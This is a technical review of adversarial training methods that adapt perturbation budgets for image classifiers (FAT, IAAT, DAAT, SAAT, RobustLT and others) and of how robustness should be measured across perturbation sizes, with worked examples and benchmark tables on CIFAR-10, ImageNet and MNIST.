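Balaji and colleagues also trained networks with fixed budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Larger budgets increased robustness and lowered clean accuracy. A network trained at 8/255 did well against large test attacks and poorly against small ones, while one trained at 2/255 did the reverse, as in the linear example with two features. An adaptive rule has to beat all of these fixed budgets, because reducing a fixed budget also raises clean accuracy and lowers robustness.

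### Stopping near the boundary

Max-margin adversarial training (MMA), by Ding and colleagues, tries to increase each image's boundary distance d up to a cap. For a correctly classified image, the quantity to minimise is:

max(0, cap − d)

With a cap of 8, the three images have terms of 6, 3 and 0. Moving either of the first two images one unit further from the boundary lowers its term by one, so the first has no more priority than the second, although its term is twice as large. The third image doesn't need to move further. Images that the network gets wrong have the ordinary loss instead. To increase d, MMA searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the answer and trains on the resulting point with the original label. The first image's training perturbation is therefore about 2 units long, and it gets longer as the image moves away from the boundary. MMA thus assumes that the useful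 training point is on the boundary and that distance beyond the cap has no value.

Friendly adversarial training (FAT) keeps the budget of 8 but stops PGD once the network misclassifies the image, or a few steps later. The first two images end up just past the boundary, and the third gets the full attack. The assumption is that the network learns enough from examples just past the boundary, and that pushing them further into the other class harms training.

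Yang and Xu, in *One Size Does NOT Fit All*, compared FAT with plain adversarial training at a perturbation limit of 0.031, using a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, FAT raised clean accuracy from 84.7% to 88.3% and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 43.7% to 43.3%. On SVHN, clean accuracy rose by 0.8 points and AutoAttack accuracy fell by 0.5. FAT thus traded a small loss of robustness for higher clean accuracy, and stopping early also saves attack steps.

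Yang and Xu were surprised to find that FAT's training perturbations still had the full ℓ∞ length. A random starting point could explain this, because the largest of its 3,072 random changes is nearly always close to the limit before the attack takes a step. If so, FAT mainly reduces how far the perturbation moves in a harmful direction, which its ℓ∞ length doesn't show.

Xie, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Adversarial Training*, object even to training on the boundary itself, because perturbed images from two classes can meet there with opposite labels. Their method has three steps:

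1. Find a short ℓ2 perturbation for each image with DeepFool.
2. Calculate the average length and cut any longer perturbation down to it.
3. Multiply every perturbation by 0.9.

If the DeepFool lengths were 2, 5 and 12, the average would be 6.3 and the final lengths would be 1.8, 4.5 and 5.7. None of these perturbations reaches the boundary. Xie and colleagues prove that training a one-layer network with this rule finds the most robust boundary between two points, while training with uncut and unscaled perturbations doesn't. But ordinary training also finds that boundary in their example, though more slowly, so the proof is little evidence that shortened perturbations make a network more robust. They report competitive results over a range of attack strengths on several datasets of small images, but they don't test against AutoAttack.

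### Adding an example beyond the budget

Helper-based adversarial training (HAT), by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, addresses excessive distance between training images and the decision boundary by keeping the usual perturbation δ and adding a helper image, x + 2δ, to the training data. Its label is the class that an ordinarily trained network assigns to x + δ.

For the first image in the example, suppose the ordinary network classifies the version at 8 units as a deer. The helper image at 16 units then gets the label "deer". This discourages the robust network from pushing the boundary far past 8 units in that direction, which could make it misclassify real deer. HAT assumes that points outside the budget contain useful information about where robustness should end. It also needs an ordinarily trained network and extra computation for the helper images.

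### A budget for each image

Instance-adaptive adversarial training (IAAT), the method of Balaji and colleagues, stores a separate budget for every training image. Training starts with about ten epochs at one shared budget on CIFAR-10, because an untrained network gets most images wrong and would quickly drive all the budgets down. After that, the algorithm updates each image's budget as follows:

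1. Attack with the previous budget plus a small step γ. If the network still gives the right answer, choose this larger budget.
2. Otherwise, attack with the previous budget. If the network withstands it, keep that budget.
3. If both attacks succeed, choose the previous budget minus γ.
4. Move the stored budget part of the way to the chosen value and use it for the training attack.

Images that the network misclassifies before any attack stay unperturbed. In the example, the budgets of the first two images fall from 8 towards 2 and 5, while the third rises above 8 towards 12. Both IAAT and MMA follow the boundary, but IAAT keeps increasing the budget for an image that is already 8 units away. It also sets a smaller budget for the image at 2 units, which never has to withstand much more than it already can. This assumes that an image's current distance from the boundary shows how much robustness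 is feasible for it.

Images with small budgets often looked ambiguous, and an attack at 16/255 could visibly change their class. Images with large budgets had an obvious class and kept it when attacked. This supports the assumption for the images that Balaji and colleagues show, but an image can also be close to the decision boundary because the network has learned it badly.

At a test budget of 8/255, IAAT raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.2% to 87.3%, while accuracy under 1,000-step PGD fell from 42.4% to 41.2%. For a wider network, IAAT raised clean accuracy from 86.9% to 91.3% (90.7% in a second table) and PGD accuracy from 44.8% to 46.5%, but accuracy under attacks transferred from another network fell by 4.6 points. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18's clean accuracy rose by 8.8 points and its PGD accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

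The ImageNet results show how much the verdict depends on the test budget. Balaji and colleagues compared IAAT with a fixed training budget of 16/255, using a ResNet-50 and attacks aimed at a random wrong class:

| Test budget | Fixed 16/255 | IAAT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.0% | 62.7% |
| 4/255 | 50.9% | 61.5% |
| 8/255 | 49.1% | 54.6% |
| 12/255 | 44.7% | 39.9% |
| 16/255 | 35.8% | 22.7% |

IAAT is better at test perturbations up to at least 8/255 and worse from 12/255 up, so testing only at 8/255 would make it seem to improve everything. On CIFAR-10, its results lie above the curve for fixed budgets, so it seems to do more there than imitate a smaller fixed budget. However, none of these tests used AutoAttack.

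### Calibrating the budget with a second classifier

Data-adaptive adversarial training (DAAT), by Yang and Xu, also sets a budget for each image, but asks a second classifier whether the attack went too far. This calibration network learns only from unperturbed images, although it shares internal features with the network under training. For each perturbed image, let s be the highest class probability it predicts minus the probability of the correct class. The next budget is:

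new budget = min(8/255, old budget × ρ/s)

The setting ρ is the margin by which a perturbation may overstep. For example, suppose ρ = 0.2 and the calibration network gives a perturbed image a 60% probability of being a deer and 20% of being a bird, its true class. Then s is 0.4, and a budget of 8/255 drops to 4/255. If the next attack gives s = 0.1, the budget doubles to 8/255.

Yang and Xu start with ρ = 0.05 and raise it to 0.2 and then 0.3 late in training, so the attacks become stronger as the network improves. The rule assumes that useful examples can be somewhat past the ordinary boundary but not deep inside another class. It can't raise the third image's budget above 8.

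On CIFAR-10, DAAT raised clean accuracy from 84.7% with plain adversarial training to 88.3%, and AutoAttack accuracy from 43.7% to 44.3%. On SVHN, the gains were 1.1 and 1.2 points. Combining DAAT with TRADES or MART also raised clean accuracy on both datasets, and raised AutoAttack accuracy in three of the four cases. When Yang and Xu raised the cap by a quarter on CIFAR-10, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 48.9% to 51.7%, but clean accuracy fell from 88.3% to 86.9%. The results therefore depend on the cap as well as on the rule for shrinking budgets below it.

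The following table gives the perturbation lengths for the three images, assuming perfect attacks and a boundary that stays still:

| Rule | Distance 2 | Distance 5 | Distance 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| MMA, cap of 8 | 2 | 5 | not needed |
| FAT | just over 2 | just over 5 | 8 |
| Blind training | 1.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| HAT | 8, helper at 16 | 8, helper at 16 | 8, helper at 16 |
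| IAAT | about 2 | about 5 | about 12 |
| DAAT | up to 8 | up to 8 | 8 |

For FAT, the table counts only the distance moved towards the boundary. The DAAT lengths depend on ρ and the calibration network's boundary.

### Fixing the loss instead of the budget

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training*, let the loss determine the size. Like the earlier study by Yu, Han and colleagues, they blame robust overfitting on attacks that become too weak as the network improves. Their method, SAAT, looks for a perturbed image whose loss only just reaches a chosen floor ρ. (This ρ is a loss, unlike the margin in DAAT.)

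SAAT starts its search with a perturbation budget of zero and leaves the image unperturbed if its loss is already above the floor. Otherwise, the budget rises by 2/255 and PGD takes up to three steps, and this repeats until the loss reaches the floor or the budget reaches a cap. SAAT therefore assumes that the best example has a certain difficulty, wherever it lies relative to the boundary. Boundary distances of 2, 5 and 12 alone don't determine its budgets, because two images at the same distance can have different losses.

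Yu, Zhou and colleagues found that SAAT didn't converge when the floor was too high (above 2.2). A likely reason is that guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so with such a floor the network has to train on images where it can hardly do better than guess.

They tested a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table shows the best checkpoint for each setting:

| Training method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
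|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 82.0% | 52.6% | 48.2% |
| SAAT, cap 8/255, floor 1.5 | 83.0% | 52.9% | 45.5% |
| SAAT, cap 14/255, floor 1.7 | 76.4% | 56.3% | 48.9% |
| SAAT, cap 20/255, floor 1.5 | 71.9% | 56.1% | 46.0% |

With perturbations capped at 8/255, SAAT can weaken the attacks on some images but cannot strengthen any. This raised clean accuracy and slightly raised PGD accuracy, but it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.7 points. That is a reason to be cautious about IAAT, which also weakens the attack on vulnerable images and whose robustness figures come from PGD.

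Raising the cap to 14/255 increased AutoAttack accuracy by 0.6 points over plain training but lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 points. It helped more against robust overfitting, with AutoAttack accuracy at 47.2% at the end of training, compared with 42.9% for plain training. But stopping plain training early gave 48.2%, so most of that advantage didn't require a new rule. Raising the cap further to 20/255 lowered both clean and AutoAttack accuracy.

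### Larger budgets for rare classes

The rules so far treat two images alike if they are equally easy to attack, even if one shows a cat and the other a deer. *Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets budgets by class, for training sets in which a few classes have most of the images. Networks trained on such data favour the common classes, and an attacker can exploit this by targeting the rare ones.

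Their theory uses a linear classifier and two classes whose examples are normally distributed around opposite centres. Each input feature has either a strong signal μ₁ or a weak signal μ₂. They prove that if a class's training budget and the test budget are both between μ₂ and μ₁, no training step reduces the weights on strong features, increases the weights on weak ones, or raises the class's robust error.

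The useful range matches Min and colleagues' result for linear models, in which training keeps only features whose signal exceeds the budget. In the earlier example, where the signals are 1 and 0.3, the range is 0.3 to 1.

The proof has a gap because it changes one weight while leaving the others alone, even though the setup fixes the length of the weight vector. It also assumes that the attack finds the exact worst case and that each step finds better weights, neither of which holds for a deep network.

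A second theorem covers balance between the classes. The common class pushes the boundary towards the rare one, and a larger attack on the rare class pushes it back. If the common class has K times as many examples, the rare class needs the budget:

ε_rare = A − √[(A − ε_common)² − 2σ² ln K / ‖w‖₁²]

Here A is the average signal weighted by the classifier's weights w, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of those weights, and σ is the noise. If A = 0.7, σ/‖w‖₁ = 0.1, K = 50 and the common class has a budget of 0.4, the rare class needs a budget of about 0.59. Both budgets are in the useful range of 0.3 to 1.

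Zhang, Guo and colleagues' own condition doesn't guarantee their conclusion that some pair of budgets always gives both robustness and balance. If σ/‖w‖₁ were 0.2 in the example, the common class's budget would have to be below about 0.14 for balance but above 0.3 to be in the useful range. They acknowledge that the square-root relationship with ln K depends on their assumptions, and say the more general lesson is to raise the budget as a class becomes rarer.

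### Results with unequal classes

Their training method, RobustLT, sets the budget for class y as:

ε_y = (1 − α)ε + αε × √(ln K_y) / (average of √(ln K) over all training images)

K_y is the size of the largest class divided by the size of class y, and α controls how unequal the budgets are. The average budget over all training images stays at ε. RobustLT also raises every budget gradually from zero. In most of the CIFAR-10 experiments, this increase takes place over the first 80% of training.

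In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the largest class had 50 times as many images as the smallest, ε was 8/255 and α was 0.3. The formula gives a final budget of 5.6/255 for the most common class and about 12.9/255 for the rarest. The table compares four existing methods with and without RobustLT, on a wide network tested at 8/255. RoBal and AT-BSL already adjust the loss for class frequency, and AWP stands for adversarial weight perturbation.

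| Base method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 58.3%, 61.6% | 26.2%, 27.5% |
| AWP | 59.7%, 65.2% | 27.5%, 27.6% |
| RoBal | 72.7%, 74.6% | 28.9%, 31.0% |
| AT-BSL | 77.1%, 77.6% | 34.6%, 37.5% |

RobustLT raised both accuracies in each row. The AutoAttack gain with AWP is smaller than the variation between runs, but the other three gains are well above it.

AT-BSL improved average robustness by making the model more robust on rare classes, but it became less robust on the most common ones. Accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 38.0% to 42.1% overall, and from 28.6% to 36.0% for the eight rarest classes. These figures imply that accuracy under the same attack fell from about 75% to 67% for the two most common classes. When the imbalance was more extreme, with the largest class 100 times the size of the smallest, overall robustness rose again, but clean accuracy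 fell by 1.5 points for AT-BSL and 0.7 for RoBal.

The gain also depended on the network. With AT-BSL on a ResNet-18, RobustLT raised overall PGD accuracy by only 0.5 points. RobustLT combines class budgets with a long warm-up, so its full gain can't be attributed to either one alone. Zhang, Guo and colleagues varied the two settings separately and found that raising either one improved robustness up to a point. They also note that unequal budgets alone don't always increase clean accuracy, and they credit the warm-up for the gain in both clean accuracy and robustness.

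### Training beyond 8/255

Dong and colleagues attributed the failure of training at very large budgets to unstable gradients. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) found that the starting weights matter too. On MNIST, adversarial training from random weights couldn't lower the loss enough at budgets above about 0.35. The researchers then took a network trained at 0.3 and trained it for five more epochs at 0.4. It correctly classified 90% of test images attacked at 0.4, compared with 15% for a network trained only at 0.3, and both were 98% accurate on clean images. Raising the budget gradually from zero worked equally well, but starting from a network trained only on clean images didn't help.

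The loss along a straight line from random starting weights to the final weights formed a smooth bowl at small perturbation budgets but not at large ones. The lack of a bowl shape could stop gradient steps from reaching a good solution. Starting from a network trained at a budget of 0.3 made the loss curve at 0.4 much closer to a bowl.

On CIFAR-10, they started from a ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 and tested it with 200 steps of PGD:

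| Training budget | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Moving to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy by 12 points and raised robustness at 16/255 by 14 points. Moving to 32/255 lowered robustness at 8/255 by almost half and gave 16% accuracy at 32/255, which is not much better than guessing. A schedule can therefore get training started, but it doesn't make every budget worth using.

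Network size matters as well. Yu, Zhou and colleagues report that training at 40/255 collapsed for a PreAct ResNet-18, while a wider network learned normally. Shaeiri and colleagues, however, tried other architectures and thought the choice played no major role.

Falling loss at a very large budget can also be misleading. Shaeiri and colleagues managed to train networks on MNIST at budgets of 0.5 and above, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attacker with that budget can turn every pixel the same grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If the training loss falls below what guessing would give, PGD must be missing some attacks.

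Well before that point, a large perturbation may change the true class of some images, making the original label wrong. Addepalli and colleagues (2022) address this with oracle-aligned adversarial training, in which the oracle is a person's judgement of the image. The network should keep the original label if a large perturbation leaves that judgement unchanged, but it shouldn't have to be fully confident in the label if the perturbation could change the judgement. Their method raises the budget during training, uses a measure of visual similarity to produce some large perturbations that preserve the class, and softens the target for others. They report better robustness than earlier methods at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and gains at 8/255 too. This rule assumes that perturbations carry useful information as long as the object stays recognisable, and no single ℓ∞ budget matches that limit for every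 image.

### Which gains survive AutoAttack?

FAT, DAAT and SAAT have AutoAttack results at practically the same test budget on ordinary CIFAR-10. The table shows the change from each study's own baseline, in percentage points:

| Rule and baseline | Change in clean accuracy | Change under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FAT, plain training | +3.6 | −0.4 |
| DAAT, plain training | +3.7 | +0.7 |
| DAAT, TRADES | +1.6 | +0.6 |
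| DAAT, MART | +3.2 | +0.1 |
| SAAT, cap 8/255, plain training | +1.0 | −2.7 |
| SAAT, cap 14/255, plain training | −5.7 | +0.6 |
| SAAT, cap 9/255, AWP | −2.0 | +0.7 |

DAAT is the only rule here that improves both clean and robust accuracy, but its gains in robustness are smaller than the differences between papers' baselines. With similar networks, plain adversarial training scored 43.7% under AutoAttack in Yang and Xu's comparison and 48.2% at its best checkpoint in Yu, Zhou and colleagues' comparison. DAAT's 44.3% would look like a loss of almost four points against the second baseline. Its gain in clean accuracy is better supported, since it is several times larger than the gain in robustness and appears with every base method.

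The methods differ more in compute than in robustness. With a cap of 14/255, SAAT needs up to 21 PGD steps for an image that never reaches the loss floor, compared with the usual seven to ten. IAAT can need two attacks to choose a budget and a third to make the training example. DAAT adds a small classifier and one more prediction for each perturbed image. RobustLT adds almost no compute because it only changes the budget and the step size. FAT can use less compute than plain training.

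### What to fix, vary and report

A fair comparison of these rules needs the same norm, network, number of epochs and test attack, which should be at least AutoAttack at one common test budget. It also needs the same method of choosing the checkpoint, using images outside the test set. Otherwise, early stopping alone can make a larger difference than any rule in the table above.

A new rule should first be compared with plain training at several fixed budgets. For a target of 8/255, budgets of perhaps 4/255, 6/255, 8/255, 10/255 and 12/255 give a curve of clean accuracy against robust accuracy, and the rule is only useful if it lands above that curve. Each part of the rule then needs its own run, which for RobustLT means class budgets without the warm-up and the warm-up without class budgets. A control that randomly reassigns the same budgets among the images would also help. If it does just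 as well, any benefit comes from the spread of sizes rather than from matching them to boundary distances.

A report should give clean and robust accuracy at the best and final checkpoints, over several runs, with the number of attack steps as a measure of compute. It should include a few test budgets on either side of the target, since IAAT's advantage on ImageNet disappeared between 8/255 and 12/255. For adaptive rules, it should also give the lengths of the perturbations used in training, because the nominal budget no longer describes them. If the classes are unequal in size or difficulty, it should give accuracy for each class to show whether robustness has increased or only moved from one class to another.

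## How should robustness be measured across perturbation sizes?

Researchers should measure robustness as a curve of accuracy against perturbation size, by estimating how far each test image is from the decision boundary. Robust accuracy at one perturbation size is a single point on that curve, and the average boundary distance is the area under it, so models with very different curves can match on either number. The curve also depends on the attacks used to estimate the distances, because a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

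### Testing at a fixed budget

The most common test fixes a budget ε and reports robust accuracy at that budget. AutoAttack, the standard tool for this, runs four attacks in turn and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, list the four:

1. APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, with the ordinary cross-entropy loss
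2. APGD with a loss that divides one difference between logits by another
3. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), which looks for the closest boundary point, so that the test only has to check whether the result fits within ε
4. Square, which tries random square-shaped changes and needs no gradients

AutoAttack's second loss, the difference of logits ratio, does not change when every logit is multiplied by 10, so AutoAttack avoids the weakness in plain PGD that made GAIRAT look robust. AutoAttack also includes Square, which does not use gradients and can therefore succeed even when a defence hides them.

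RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It lists a CIFAR-10 network from 2019 at 59.53% accuracy for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. In May 2026, the top accuracy for the same dataset and budget was 71.1% on CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a third-party list. That list includes only three of RobustBench's many results, so the best result could be higher.

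In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues reported AutoAttack results for 30 published networks on 1,000 images each. The best scores were 67.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 77.1% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and 53.9% on ImageNet at 4/255. With 1,000 images, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

### Searching for the shortest perturbation

A minimum-norm attack looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction. This is harder than raising the loss within a budget, because the attack has to both keep the perturbation short and cause a mistake. The C&W attack adds these two goals together, with a weight C on causing the mistake. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues found in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that the best C ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across MNIST images, so C&W has to search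 for it separately for each image.

Their own attack, DDN, needs no such weight because it updates the direction and the length of the perturbation separately. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbed image, scale it to a set step length and add it to the perturbation. This turns the perturbation towards higher loss.
2. Check whether the current image already fools the network. If it does, cut the target length by 5%. If it doesn't, raise the target length by 5%.
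3. Rescale the new perturbation to exactly the target length, then clip any pixel values outside the valid range.

At the end, DDN returns the shortest perturbation that fooled the network.

For example, take the linear classifier f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 again, with the point (1, 1) at a distance of 0.4 from the boundary. The gradient points straight at the boundary, so the direction is right after one step and only the length needs to change. DDN starts with a target length of 1 and raises it to 1.05 because the original point is on the correct side. It cuts the length 19 times, to 0.396, which falls just short of the boundary. It then alternates between raising and cutting. Since 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, each pair of steps shortens the perturbation by 0.25%, and after 51 steps DDN has found an adversarial perturbation of length 0.4007.

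When the boundary is curved, the direction also keeps changing, and the attack can settle on a point that is closer than its neighbours but not the closest overall. DDN is still efficient. On MNIST, its average perturbation length after 100 iterations was within 5% of C&W's, which took about 54,000 gradient computations.

FAB works more like DeepFool, but it also pulls each new point back towards the original image. FMN (Fast Minimum-Norm) resembles DDN but covers more norms. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes FMN as alternating between lowering the budget for as long as the image fools the network and moving the perturbation towards a misclassification within that budget. It starts with no limit on the perturbation's size. According to *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), FMN found smaller perturbations than competing attacks in the ℓ0 and ℓ1 norms but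 was only comparable to them in ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

### From distances to a curve

Knowing the exact minimum perturbation for each image would give the whole robustness curve, because one could count the correctly classified images whose minimum perturbation exceeds each budget. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) builds curves this way from minimum-norm attacks. For attacks with a fixed budget, it uses binary search to find the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each image. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) plots error instead of accuracy, so its curves rise with the budget.

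Suppose two models classify the same four images correctly. Model A's boundary distances are 1, 1, 9 and 9, and model B's are 4, 5, 5 and 6.

| Budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% |
| 4.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 5.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 8 | 50% | 0% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

At a budget of 3, B withstands twice as many attacks as A. At 8, A withstands half of the attacks and B withstands none. Both models have an average and median distance of 5, so neither summary distinguishes them. Only the curve shows that two of A's images are easy to attack and two are hard, while B's four images are all about equally hard.

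The same problem occurs with real networks. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) argue in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that measuring robustness at a single budget misses properties needed for a reliable comparison. Scionis and colleagues ranked their networks with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks changed rank by at least five places across budgets, and under ℓ∞ all ten ImageNet networks changed by at least two. Some of these changes may reflect tiny differences in accuracy, or budgets that matter little in practice, but others are substantial. For example, one ImageNet network led another by 53.9% to 45.2% at 4/255 but fell behind it at larger budgets.

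To avoid choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index (DOI), which divides the area under a model's curve by the area under an ideal curve. For each image, the ideal curve uses the greatest distance that any model in the pool achieved. On ImageNet, the network with the best accuracy at 4/255, where it led by one image, ranked fourth on this index.

However, the area under a robustness curve is the average boundary distance, with misclassified images counted as zero. Model A's curve has a height of 1 up to a budget of 1 and one half from there to 9, which gives an area of 1 + 4 = 5. B's area is also 5. If the four images are in the order listed, the ideal distances are 4, 5, 9 and 9, and both models get a DOI of 74%. The index therefore removes the arbitrary budget but, like any mean, doesn't capture how the distances are distributed. Scionis and colleagues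 acknowledge that the area doesn't show whether a model is more robust to small perturbations or to large ones.

### Real attacks give only upper bounds

The length of a perturbation found by an attack is an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, so a robust accuracy curve built from these lengths lies on or above the true curve. If the true distances for model A are 1, 1, 9 and 9 but an attack finds 2, 2, 9 and 9, measured robust accuracy at a budget of 1.5 will be 100% instead of the true 50%.

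This error can reverse a comparison. Rony and colleagues tested two MNIST networks on 1,000 images, one from Mądry and colleagues and one that they had adversarially trained with DDN. The table gives accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5:

| Attack | Mądry's network | DDN-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 93.1% | 92.7% |
| C&W | 73.0% | 88.0% |
| DDN | 69.9% | 87.6% |
| Shortest perturbation from any of the three | 67.3% | 87.2% |

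Mądry's network looks slightly more robust than the other network when tested with DeepFool alone, but it is 20 points behind when tested with all three attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, so an ℓ2 test favours the other network, but that can't explain why the ranking depends on which attacks are used.

Taking the shortest perturbation found for each image, as in the last row, can only improve the estimate. Scionis and colleagues apply the same principle to a larger set of attacks, including a minimum-norm version of APGD, and give more computation to the attacks that contribute most. At AutoAttack's standard ℓ∞ budgets, their strongest combination did about as well as AutoAttack, with measured accuracy averaging 0.2 points higher on 13 held-out networks. In ℓ2 it did better than AutoAttack, lowering measured accuracy by an average of 1.5 points. For one ImageNet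 network, accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 3 fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. AutoAttack's figures therefore seem close to the best available estimate at the standard ℓ∞ budgets, which researchers have studied most, and less tight elsewhere.

Because more computation can only lower a curve, Scionis and colleagues suggest a first comparison that takes little computation. If a new model's curve under a weak attack is already below an established model's curve under a strong one, researchers can reject the new model without further tests. This works only if the established model's measured curve is close to its true curve, because otherwise a better attack might lower it by even more.

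### Checks that expose a failed attack

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the search went wrong, and robust accuracy at a single perturbation size isn't enough to tell which. Measuring accuracy at several sizes can expose a failed search, because some patterns across sizes are impossible with a perfect attack.

Robust accuracy should never rise with the budget, so an attack that does worse at 8/255 than at 4/255 must have missed adversarial examples at 8/255. This check needs a separate run at each budget, because a curve computed from one set of distances can't rise, however bad the attack was. A binary search over budgets can also hide the problem, since it assumes that an attack that works at one budget works at every larger one.

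Robust accuracy should also reach zero at very large budgets. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 1 lets the attacker turn any picture into any other, so no classifier that recognises more than one class can withstand a perfect attack. For this reason, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) records attack success with an unlimited budget. With no limit on perturbation size, DeepFool fooled Mądry's MNIST network on only 91.6% of images, so the other 8.4% are failures of the attack.

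A third check is to keep the budget fixed and add another restriction. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) limited how far any single colour value could move under a fixed ℓ1 budget. On one ImageNet network, the success rate of APGD rose from 63.5% with no cap to 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search had missed successful perturbations for at least 15% of the images.

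If an attack already searches well, more computation should change its success rate little. On another ImageNet network, Shirian and colleagues ran APGD five times from different starting points. The success rate with no cap on perturbation size rose from 88.7% after one run to 92.4% after five, while the rate with a cap of 64/255 rose from 92.7% to 94.4%. The gap between the two rates halved, which suggests that poor searches caused at least part of it.

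Passing these checks doesn't prove that an attack is strong. An attack that overestimates every boundary distance by a factor of two still produces a curve that falls smoothly to zero. C&W fooled Mądry's MNIST network on every image when the perturbation size was unlimited, but the accuracy it measured at size 1.5 was still almost six percentage points too high. More attack steps don't always help either, as GAIRAT showed.

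### Comparing the attacks themselves

Since true boundary distances are unknown, Cinà and colleagues compared each attack with the best result from any attack. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and the more promising ones on four ImageNet networks. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. For attacks that use a fixed perturbation size, they searched for the smallest size that worked.

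Their optimality score compares the area under an attack's robustness curve with the area under the curve from the shortest perturbations found by any attack. For model A, the shortest distances are 1, 1, 9 and 9, which give an area of 5. The attack that found distances of 2, 2, 9 and 9 has an area of 5.5, and an attack that never succeeded would have an area of 9. The first attack's optimality is therefore (9 − 5.5)/(9 − 5), or 87.5%.

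On CIFAR-10, the best attack depended on the norm:

| Norm | Best attack | Optimality |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 98.4% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 93.2% |
| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD | 92.9% |
| ℓ∞ | APGD aimed at several wrong classes in turn | 97.6% |

No attack reached 100%, so combining them still helps. FMN was among the top five in ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, while FAB wasn't in the top five for any norm. APGD did very well even though it was designed for fixed budgets. Nearly all of the best attacks use a step size that doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, and the winners all shrink their steps during the attack.

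The implementation mattered as much as the algorithm. APGD scored 90.9% in the ℓ1 norm with its original code but about 26% in another library, which ran five random starts instead of one and used up its allowance before trying smaller perturbation budgets. With no limit on perturbation size, that version still fooled the networks on 98.8% of images, so the unlimited-budget check would hardly have revealed the problem. On ImageNet, the original APGD code scored 39.1% in ℓ∞ and a reimplementation scored 97%. The main difference Cinà and colleagues report between the two is the default loss.

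One implementation of DeepFool scored only 40.6% in ℓ2. This is a concern for research that uses DeepFool to measure boundary distance, including the active-learning method DFAL and blind adversarial training. How far DeepFool overshoots seems to depend on the network. On a small, ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, Rony and colleagues found an average perturbation length of 0.180 with DeepFool and 0.148 with DDN. On a wide one, the averages were 0.509 with DeepFool and 0.128 with the shortest perturbation from three attacks. DeepFool may still rank images roughly correctly by distance if it overshoots by a similar factor on every image, but its lengths are poor estimates of the distances.

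### Distance in one norm and safety in another

A longer average distance in one norm doesn't imply a longer distance in another. Suppose two linear classifiers take four numbers as input and both have a score of 4 at some point. P has the weights (4, 0, 0, 0) and Q has (2, 2, 2, 2). The distances to their boundaries are:

| Classifier | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

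The classifiers are equally robust in ℓ2. Q is twice as robust as the other in ℓ1, where the attacker does best to change only one number. It is half as robust in ℓ∞, where the attacker can change all four numbers by the full amount.

Robustness to ℓ∞ attacks guarantees very little robustness to ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 8/255 can't change any value by more than 8/255, so a model that withstands every ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 also withstands every ℓ2 attack up to 8/255, or about 0.03. The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. The same is true of ℓ1 attacks up to about 0.03, but Scionis and colleagues used a budget of 12.

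Their AutoAttack results show how much this matters on CIFAR-10. The first two rows are ResNet-18 networks from the same source:

| Norm used in training | ℓ1 budget 12 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 | ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 5.3% | 65.7% | 57.6% |
| ℓ2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| ℓ1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |

The ℓ∞-trained network scores 13.5 points higher than the ℓ2-trained one in ℓ∞ but almost 38 points lower in ℓ1. The network trained on all three norms scores lower than the ℓ2-trained one in every column, though differences in architecture and training could explain this.

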